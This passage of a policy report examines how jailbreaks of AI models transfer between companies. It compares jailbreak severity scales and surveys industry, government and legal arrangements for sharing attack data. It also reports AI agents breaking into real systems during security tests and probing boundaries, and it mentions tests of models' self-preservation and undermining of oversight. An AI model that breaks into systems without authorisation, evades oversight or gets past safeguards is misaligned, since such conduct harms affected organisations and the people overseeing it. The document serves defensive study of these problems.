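Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical AI model that someone jailbreaks to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output adds nothing to what existing tools can do, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

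This seems the right way to measure marginal risk, but it makes the rating depend on one comparison. If Anthropic's findings about the Amazon report are correct, capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. If the technique could also have revealed flaws that only Mythos can find, it might have scored high on capability gain and breadth, and news coverage has since made it easy to discover. The company whose model has the weakness has a strong interest in the lower rating and is also likely to be the first to score the jailbreak.

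### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Like Anthropic's scale, it is for jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards, and its four components closely resemble Anthropic's axes. Kumari's *Explained* phrases them as questions: what new or restricted capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad or powerful that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use in practice, and how easily others can find and reproduce it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks.

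The framework scores each component from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware, and separates how severe a jailbreak is from how likely somebody is to use it. As with Log4Shell, the baseline for capability gain moves as public tools improve.

Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on the rating. Anthropic's draft has only a limited ceiling, because scoring ends only when the gain is zero. Under that draft, a jailbreak with a small gain could still score high by being broad, easy to use and widely known. A ceiling presumably prevents this, and a floor should prevent a company from rating a very dangerous capability as minor just because the technique is hard to find. Both changes make measuring capability gain even more important.

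### A score that counts vendors

0DIN, a bug bounty programme that pays researchers for reporting jailbreaks, takes a different approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10, and the programme uses it on the hundreds of submissions it receives each month. The formula is

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of vendors affected, meaning the companies that develop the models, and BM is the share of models affected. RT, for retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects for which the technique works, and FD, for fidelity, is the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and the output scores 80% for quality:

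| Component | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors (BV) | 3/5 | 25% | 0.150 |
| Models (BM) | 7/10 | 15% | 0.105 |
| Subjects (RT) | 2/3 | 30% | 0.200 |
| Quality (FD) | 4/5 | 30% | 0.240 |
| Sum | | 100% | 0.695 |

Ten times the sum gives a score of 6.95.

The same technique would score 5.05 if it worked on only one vendor and one model, and 8.40 if it worked on all five vendors and all ten models. A technique's reach across companies can therefore change its score by more than three points.

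The vendor share can also be converted into a transfer rate. If a technique found on one of V vendors works on a share BV of all of them, then among the other vendors it works on

(V × BV − 1) / (V − 1)

In the example, this is (5 × 0.6 − 1) / 4 = 50%. The average of this figure over a representative sample of attacks found on one company's models would be the average transfer rate from that company to the other four. The score doesn't show which companies were affected, so building a transfer matrix would require the results for each company.

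0DIN's submissions are not a representative sample either. A technique qualifies only if it affects at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Cohere's Command R, which 0DIN considers too prone to breaking their own rules. This requirement is sensible for a programme that pays for discoveries, but it excludes attacks that work only on those models, so transfer from them would look more common than it is.

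| | Anthropic's CJS | Forum's framework | 0DIN's JEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain | Capability gain | Quality of the output |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Capability scope | Retargetability |
| Effort needed | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Not scored |
| Ease of finding the technique | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Not scored |
| Other companies' systems affected | Not scored | Not scored | 40% of the score |

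Neither industry scale measures transfer. The definition of "breadth" in Anthropic's draft mentions the number of targets, but these are the software or computers under attack, not the AI models being jailbroken. Anthropic also calls this axis universality. A jailbreak could get the highest breadth score while working on only one company's model.

The scales can move in opposite directions. If five companies have equally capable models and somebody finds a technique that breaks all five, JEF gives it full marks for vendors. On the CJS scale, each company could score capability gain as zero, on the grounds that attackers can get the same help from the other four, and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic's draft measures the gain against what attackers can already use, but it doesn't settle whether a rival's jailbroken model counts. It would be safer to exclude help that other systems provide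 only because the same technique works on them, since otherwise a jailbreak could look harmless because it transfers well.

JEF has the opposite weakness because it ignores what attackers could already do. One of its five standard tests checks whether a model will recite the opening of a Harry Potter book, which anyone can find in a library. A technique that extracts this passage from every vendor's models earns the full 40% for reach.

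A rating on either industry scale also applies only to a technique on a particular system. A jailbreak that unlocks nothing new on a weak model, and is therefore rated CJS-0 there, may be serious on a much more capable model with similar filters. The Gray Swan competition suggests that most attacks on weak models would fail on the strongest ones, but a few might work, and a company that doesn't share its CJS-0 findings wouldn't learn which.

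### The data each scale would need

To score capability gain fairly, a company needs to know what every widely available system can do on the same tasks. The results must be dated, because a new release from any company can make a serious jailbreak trivial. Much of this testing needs only ordinary access to the public models, so a neutral tester could do it without seeing the jailbreak. To test models that a company offers only to selected customers, the tester would need that company's help.

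The companies' own logs would directly help rate only one axis, discoverability. Shared fingerprints could reveal that prompts like the new one already appear in three other companies' records, in which case the technique is evidently easy to find. Rating breadth and ease of weaponization requires only tests on the affected system.

JEF's vendor and model shares take far more work to measure, because somebody has to run the technique itself on every system, judge success by the same standard, and record the failures. Bounty programmes can do this on public models.

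*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the government do such testing routinely. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each newly reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models across the industry, and judge the severity before anyone decides on a response. None of the four axes CNAS proposes for judging severity counts affected companies, but the testing would show how many there are. If this system had existed in June, officials could have had both comparisons from someone other than Anthropic, although perhaps not within a day of Jassy's call.

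The Forum could get most of the same benefit by adding to its framework a list of the systems on which somebody has tried the technique, with the date and result for each. The list should stay separate from the severity score, because a company needs the list to decide whom to warn and mainly needs the score to decide how fast to repair its own model.

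## Sharing arrangements run by companies

The Forum's members already have a channel they could use to exchange such a list. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to their most advanced models. Since then, other companies have proposed their own exchange, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. None of these arrangements has yet produced a public transfer rate.

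### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its staff spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to determine what the companies could share, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The staff also tried out briefings based on members' publications. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreak weaknesses, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

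The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. Members can share what they know about the attackers, their methods and the traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, hacking, or acting autonomously.

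The agreement covers less than this list suggests, because it is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety. It probably would not cover the image prompt that worked on both ChatGPT and Grok, and Grok's developer is not a member.

Recipients may use shared information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, training models to close known safety gaps, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding flaws in the recipient's own systems. The last use clearly allows a company to run a rival's jailbreaks on its own system to measure how well they transfer, but nothing on the list requires the company to share the result.

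The Forum says it has legal and technical infrastructure that keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but it has given few details. Useful details would include who inside a member company can open a collection of working jailbreaks and how long the company may keep it.

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum confirmed that members had shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. These datasets could help measure transfer, because companies that agree on how a model should answer such questions are closer to agreeing on what counts as a successful attack.

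The update also set out a plan to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other developers of frontier models. In May the Forum still described this expansion as work in progress.

The Frontier Model Forum says the sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no example. Its public documents also omit how many attacks members have shared, how quickly recipients respond, and whether anyone systematically replays the attacks on other members' systems. Some replaying almost certainly happens, since a repository of jailbreaks is of little use to a company that doesn't try them. The results would be the data needed for a transfer matrix of the six companies, and each company may already hold its own.

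The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, discussed the agreement before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026. He confirmed that all six members take part but gave no figures (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to disclose information that companies give it voluntarily. He also urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster. That advice favours the Forum, which runs one of the existing channels, but it has merit because no single body can compare all the records if companies split them between several.

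His advice to prioritise signal over volume is harder to reconcile with measuring transfer. A security team with limited time wants only the dangerous attacks, preferably with an explanation of why they matter. Estimating the transfer rate requires a random sample, including attacks that turn out to work nowhere else. If members share only the attacks they expect to worry their colleagues, the Forum's collection will have the same selection bias as public jailbreaks. The Forum could avoid this by sharing urgent warnings separately from a periodic random sample, which security teams would not need to read.

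### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A different group of companies has proposed a second exchange, prompted by AI models breaking into real systems during security tests. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed such break-ins at other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to develop and share security tools. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs the alliance.

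On 4 August the alliance published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which people in aviation voluntarily and confidentially report safety problems. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies usually investigate AI security incidents internally, so others don't learn from them.

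Members would report an incident if an AI system got into someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authorisation. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents regardless of intent, even if the AI system mistook the target for a simulation. Axios reported the main deadlines, and Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour one.

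| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative constraints allow |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

These rules cover some attacks much better than others. If a prompt injection makes an agent email confidential files to a stranger, the member would have to report it. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent would not seem to qualify, because the system has not broken into anything or leaked confidential information. "Affected organisations" also seems to mean the victims, so another developer whose agent is vulnerable to the same injection might hear about it only from SAFE's later analysis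 or the public report, after attackers have had weeks to try it elsewhere.

SAFE could still collect information that companies rarely publish. Members would have to preserve the prompts, the record of what the agent did, the tools it called and the permissions it had. Reviews would cover the whole system, including the model, its safeguards and the people monitoring it. This detail would often be enough to reconstruct the attack and run it on another system. The draft also allows SAFE to publish reusable tests. If several companies ran the same test and returned the results, SAFE could start building a transfer matrix, but the duties that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe don't include returning results.

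Near misses may be the most useful information for companies to share. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that nobody publishes cases in which an agent probes a boundary and fails, although other companies running similar agents need to know about them. He adds that such behaviour often has no patch and no signature to recognise it by. Failed attempts still have to be counted, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a company's three reported near misses came from ten attempts or ten million.

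The alliance plans independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls SAFE's findings. Government agencies could take part as non-voting observers. The draft doesn't include a formal safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details about themselves. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies want to share. Agreeing with a draft carries no risk, so it is weak evidence that companies would report their own break-ins, which might do them serious harm.

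The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week. By October, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). When asked about OpenAI's absence, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of companies, which leaves unclear whether OpenAI had applied. He also described the alliance as a way for Nvidia to get ahead of the debate on regulating AI, so its founders wanted more than an incident database.

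SAFE was still a draft in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. It therefore has no record of reports to judge it by.

### Direct testing between laboratories

Two companies can also compare their systems without a host. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies published their results on the same day in August (OpenAI, 2025; Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, covers tests for flattery of the user, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and ability to undermine oversight, among other things. Anthropic ran them in simulated settings with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off.

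An advantage of this kind of arrangement is that the developer can switch off its filters so that a rival can test the model without them. Repeating the test with the filters on would then show how much protection they add. Rivals also bring different ideas about what to test. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that no single team could explore all the scenarios worth trying.

The companies' reasoning models (Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini) resisted jailbreaks well, while OpenAI's conversational GPT-4.1 was susceptible, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025). These results compare the models' robustness but don't give a transfer rate. The attacks also came from the companies' own testers, not from logs of real misuse.

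The two companies later discussed making such tests a legal commitment. In September 2026, Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that they were negotiating a deal under which each would get access to the other's commercial models and agree not to keep data from the tests. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of other reporting, but the headline of the original story, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, also suggests that they never signed. Fears about liability and model copying are plausible explanations, though nobody involved has confirmed them.

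The promise not to keep data would have made the tests less useful for estimating how attacks transfer. It would make sense for conversations, because a rival could train its own model on them. If it also covered the results, neither company could have checked six months later whether an attack that once failed had started to work. A better clause would let both companies keep a table of attack numbers, system versions, dates and outcomes, and require them to delete everything else.

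Testing in pairs also becomes unwieldy as more companies join. If every pair of n companies needs its own agreement, the total is

n(n − 1) / 2

which is 15 agreements for six companies and 190 for 20. A common host needs only one agreement with each company. And if every pair uses its own tests, the results will never show whether one attack breaks all the systems.

### Comparison with the minimum record

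The table compares the three arrangements with the minimum record needed to estimate transfer. For SAFE, the entries describe the August draft.

| Item | Forum agreement | SAFE | 2025 mutual evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | Shared for at least some jailbreaks | Members preserve prompts and agent records | Each company used its own tests |
| System version and safeguards | Not public | Reviews would cover both | Named models, some safeguards off |
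| Attempts as well as successes | Not public | Some near misses, no count of attempts | Available to the testers |
| Results on other systems | Not public | Not required | Two companies' models only |
| Judging rule | Not public | A shared definition of a reportable incident | Each company's own |
| Date | Not public | Fixed by the reporting deadlines | One period in 2025 |
| How somebody found it | Not public | Probably clear from the incident review | Company testers |

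The mutual evaluation comes closest to providing the data needed to estimate transfer, because a tester who chooses the attacks knows how many failed. However, it was done only once, between two companies. The Forum has the most useful data to build on, and could collect most of what is missing by asking members to attach a short form to each jailbreak they share and another to each replay. Neither form would need to contain the attack, so the added security risk would be small. SAFE would need a larger change, since incident reports alone don't show how many attacks were tried.

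### The case for and against an industry host

Companies are well placed to do the technical work because they already hold the necessary records of versions and filters. They can also act quickly, since a member of the Forum does not have to decide whether a jailbreak meets a legal definition of an incident before passing it to the team that will repair the weakness. A public authority would find it hard to match this unless companies gave it the same access.

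Trust is another advantage of arrangements run by companies, and there is some evidence for it. The Forum's members have shared repositories of working jailbreaks with rivals, despite the risk of leaks and embarrassment. They might have refused to share them with a regulator. Still, these six companies chose to work together, so their trust is weak evidence that a larger and more varied group would share as freely.

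The Forum's small membership is a serious problem for estimating transfer. Its members make Claude, GPT and Gemini, three of the four systems in FAR.AI's test. The fourth is Grok, and Grok and Gemini were the only pair that shared any universal jailbreaks. The Forum's channel therefore doesn't cover the pair for which a warning would most obviously have been useful. An attacker looking for a weak system to practise on is also likely to choose one from outside the Forum, such as Kimi or Nvidia's Nemotron, given their results on prompt injection.

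The alliance fills part of this gap, since its members include Nvidia and the French developer Mistral. But only Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups. If Nvidia reported one attack to SAFE and OpenAI shared another through the Forum, the two would end up in different collections. The limits on sharing outside the Forum would probably stop Amazon and Microsoft from combining them.

The absence of open-weight developers limits these arrangements only partly, because anyone can download the models and a host can test attacks on them without the developers' help. The developers' logs would also be incomplete, since many people run the models on their own computers, where the developers can't see how they are used. A host would still miss attacks on the developers' own online services, which do leave logs, and would have nobody to warn when an attack works there.

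Chinese companies also run such services, but including them is politically harder. In testimony, Meserole treated foreign rivals' copying of American models as a security threat, so the Forum seems unlikely to send those rivals its jailbreaks. A host could still test the Chinese companies' public services and privately warn them about the most dangerous weaknesses. The host would learn how well attacks transfer to Chinese systems, but much less about attacks first discovered on them.

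An industry host also lacks outside checks on its results. The evidence that the Forum's sharing improves safety comes from the Forum, whose members have an interest in showing that voluntary measures work. The same companies developed its Jailbreak Rating Framework, so they would supply the attacks, rate them and report on the benefits. A member whose system did badly would have good reason to oppose publishing a transfer matrix, and in a group of six its opposition would be influential.

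The Forum could publish one combined figure without exposing any member. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company submits a random sample of 50 attacks that worked on its own system, and the other five companies try them all. This gives 6 × 50 × 5 = 1,500 results. If 330 are successes, the combined transfer rate is 22%. A company that recorded 100 successes among the 250 attacks it received would know that its own rate was 40%. It could also work out the average for the others:

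(330 − 100) / (1,500 − 250) = 18.4%

The company would learn that its system is more exposed than the average rival's, but not how any particular rival did. The public would learn whether attacks commonly transfer between the six, and whether transfer was falling from year to year. An independent party would have to verify that the samples were random, since a member could improve its figures by submitting weak attacks or testing them carelessly.

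A new industry body might provide that check. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the three companies are working on a self-regulatory organisation. They hope to launch it by early 2027 under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. An auditor could compare the Forum's figure with the members' own test records. Common rules for reporting incidents would also make companies' reports easier to combine.

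The plan also has weaknesses. The companies had wanted federal oversight but now intend to go ahead without it, and they have not settled how the authority would enforce its standards. The first round of evaluations will probably not cover Meta or many open-source developers, according to 李's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. A person who had worked with the Forum was also sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution.

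Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, made a wider promise by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside six governments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that they agreed to give early warnings and allow some independent testing of their models. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. But Mistral and Cohere, which are outside the Forum, have accepted in principle that they should warn others, so they would be good candidates for its long-planned trial with non-members.

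## Government centres, mandatory reports and public incident databases

Governments can bring together companies that would never join the same industry body, and they can make some reports compulsory. Since the start of 2025, the US government has opened or proposed three voluntary channels for information about AI threats. The US and British governments also test AI models themselves. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written laws that require developers to report serious incidents.

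### Voluntary channels in the United States

In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems. It is for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies and other governments. The playbook could cover jailbreaks, but a company that reports one usually knows only what happened on its own system. Other partners would have to try the attack on their own systems and report the results before anyone could count transfers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Trump administration has since severely reduced CISA's capacity, ended an important mechanism for collaboration and frozen many partnerships with operators of critical infrastructure.

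The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Existing ISACs each serve one industry, such as banking or water, while this would be the first to cover a technology used in all of them. Cybersecurity Dive expects it to share warnings about sophisticated phishing and autonomous malware as well as vulnerabilities in AI models. Much of the shared information might therefore concern attacks that use AI, which provide no evidence of whether a jailbreak transfers between systems.

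In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that agencies were still circulating a draft memo on the centre and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that the government was also trying not to duplicate what companies had already built. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's ISAC, had made a related point in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The administration had still not announced a launch by November.

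AI isn't one of the US government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which get federal help, including real-time threat intelligence. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants AI added to the list, with CISA as the lead agency. A former homeland security official told Johnson that agencies would fight over that role.

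The third channel already exists, but for a different kind of flaw. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, check the findings and help distribute patches. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that it launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House declined to say which companies were taking part.

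Anyone can report a flaw to Gold Eagle, even anonymously, through a web platform called VINCE, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle is for software flaws discovered by AI, and that companies should keep reporting active incidents elsewhere. Gold Eagle would therefore take flaws that Fable 5 finds in other people's code, but it was not built for jailbreaks of Fable 5.

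The law might allow a wider use. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* quotes the statutory definition of a security vulnerability, which includes any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control. If a model's safeguards count as security controls, a weakness that lets a jailbreak past them seems to qualify. But CISA's authority concerns vulnerabilities related to critical infrastructure, so a prompt injection against a bank's AI agent would fit better than a jailbreak of a public chatbot. VINCE also eventually publishes reported flaws. That works for software once a patch exists, but a jailbreak may have no complete fix, and a public description could help attackers use it on several companies' systems.

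Gold Eagle has practical problems that any organisation hosting jailbreak data would share. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who read the Amazon report on Fable 5, told Cybersecurity Dive that the team handling VINCE reports has too few analysts for a programme of this size. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target for hackers, and that the Treasury lacks the relationships with researchers and software makers that this work depends on.

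### Government institutes as neutral testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute are better placed to measure transfer. Both test several companies' models, often before release, and neither sells a competing product. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Grok's developer, xAI. These built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements therefore cover both Grok and Gemini, a pair that the Frontier Model Forum's exchange does not cover.

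The announcement says the agreements allow testing before and after release, in classified environments where necessary, and support information sharing. It does not mention comparisons between companies or publication, so it is unclear whether the centre may take an attack it found on one company's model and try it on a rival's. A company might object, since the attack could reveal something about an unreleased system.

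Companies also often give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps its experts learn what a model can do, but tests on these models don't show how well attacks transfer between the systems people use. To fill in a transfer matrix, the centre would have to repeat the attacks with each company's normal filters switched on.

The two institutes already have useful data on prompt injections because Dziemian and colleagues gave them the complete results of the Gray Swan competition. CAISI, the US centre, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security measurements. It could run the same attacks on every new model it receives and record how the transfer rates change.

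The competition also set a precedent for publication, because the transfer matrix named every model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta staff were among the paper's authors. When Gray Swan first reported the results of an earlier competition backed by the UK institute, it kept seven models anonymous at the developers' request. An anonymous matrix can show how much transfer rates vary, but a customer choosing one company's model as a backup for another's can't tell which entry applies.

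The British arrangements are somewhat more explicit about sharing. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* says cooperation may include a new programme for exchanging technical information with the institute, though the memorandum is not legally binding. Google DeepMind (2025) lists joint reports and access to its models, data and ideas among the terms of its partnership with the institute. Neither arrangement covers testing one company's attacks on another's system. Joint reports may give a company some influence over how the institute presents an awkward result.

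A neutral tester also has to be independent of the government in power, and the US centre's position has weakened. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its research, and was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

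To measure transfer, the institutes mainly need permission from the companies to reuse attacks, test the normal filters, keep the results and publish at least a combined figure. Money is probably not the main obstacle, because the test of six systems outlined earlier is small enough for either institute to run, and FAR.AI ran a larger programme as a nonprofit.

The June executive order may give the US government another opportunity to run such tests. It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. That would be long enough to replay a collection of known attacks. But the order's benchmark is classified and measures a model's hacking ability, so someone would have to add a test of the safeguards.

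### What companies must report

Mandatory reporting should bring in reports from companies that would rather stay silent, but existing laws define incidents by the harm they cause. Suppose a company's testers find a jailbreak that gets detailed help with a chemical weapon and also works on two rivals' systems. If nobody has used it to hurt anyone, the three most relevant laws would probably not require the company to report it.

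| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Certain events involving physical harm or catastrophic risk, including some deception by a model | Much the same, after amendments | Events that lead to death or other serious harm |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event |
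| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Must the company report the jailbreak? | No | No | Almost certainly not |

California's law took effect in January 2026 and lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control over a model, when either results in death or injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The jailbreak in the example fits none of these, because a person deceived the model and no harm followed.

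New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, which included a critical failure of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording might have required a company to report a serious jailbreak before anyone misused it. Later amendments brought the law, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's. They kept the shorter deadline but removed the broader definition, which would have been the most useful part for studying transfer.

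The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These are events that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the voluntary code of practice, a company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters, and ten days to report a death.

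A jailbreak is arguably a cybersecurity breach, since the Act's introductory text mentions the circumvention of safety measures when it discusses cybersecurity, but a jailbreak that harmed nobody would hardly be a serious one. Under the code, a company's report on a serious incident should also include patterns connected with it, such as data on near misses. Evidence about failed or harmless attacks could therefore reach the AI Office, but only as part of a report on a serious incident.

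Even when an attack is reported, confidentiality rules limit what other companies could learn from it. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. EU authorities have to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. These rules make candid reports more likely, but they don't provide a way to warn other developers whose systems are vulnerable to the same attack. Each report also describes an incident on one company's system, and none of the three laws requires anyone to test the attack on another company's system.

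The US federal government is still working out what it wants reported. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says that in November the task force discussed progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Voluntary disclosure may not be enough, because according to the same article, AI companies often disclosed this year's break-ins by their agents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after outside researchers had discovered them. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, points out that CISA, the agency with the most experience of sharing such information with industry, has been absent from public discussion of the task force.

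NIST, the standards institute that houses the US centre, may provide better guidance on what to record. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how companies should log and share technical evidence about AI incidents, though the road map has no deadlines. Participants at a NIST workshop wanted investigators to have the prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but worried about the sensitive information in them. The same records would let a tester repeat an attack on another system.

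### Public incident databases

Public databases are open to researchers and cover many more companies than any of these schemes. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from anyone. Most are links to news articles. Editors check the reports and group those about the same event into one record. Each record describes what happened and, where known, names the developer, the organisation using the system and the people harmed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has an incident monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI.

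These records show what kinds of harm occur, but they can't be used to calculate a transfer rate. For example, a news-based record of the prompt that produced graphic images on both ChatGPT and Grok could name both systems and describe the images, but it would normally leave out the text of the prompt, the versions of the systems and the number of attempts. Journalists also seldom write about prompts that fail.

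The share of incident records that name more than one system doesn't measure how often attacks transfer. If a database contained 1,000 jailbreak incidents and 30 of them named more than one company's system, the true transfer rate could be higher than 3%, because in most of the other 970 cases nobody would have tried the attack elsewhere. It could also be lower, since the 30 might include attacks that reached the news because they worked on several systems.

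MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, could collect better data through its ATLAS project, which catalogues methods of attacking AI systems. Since 2024, ATLAS has let organisations submit incidents confidentially. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the results with a community of contributors. A submission can contain technical evidence that a company would never give a journalist. To support an estimate of transfer, contributors would also have to replay one another's attacks and report the failures. Analysts would need to know at least which system each attack originally targeted, and removing identifying details can hide this.

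### The record of earlier sharing schemes

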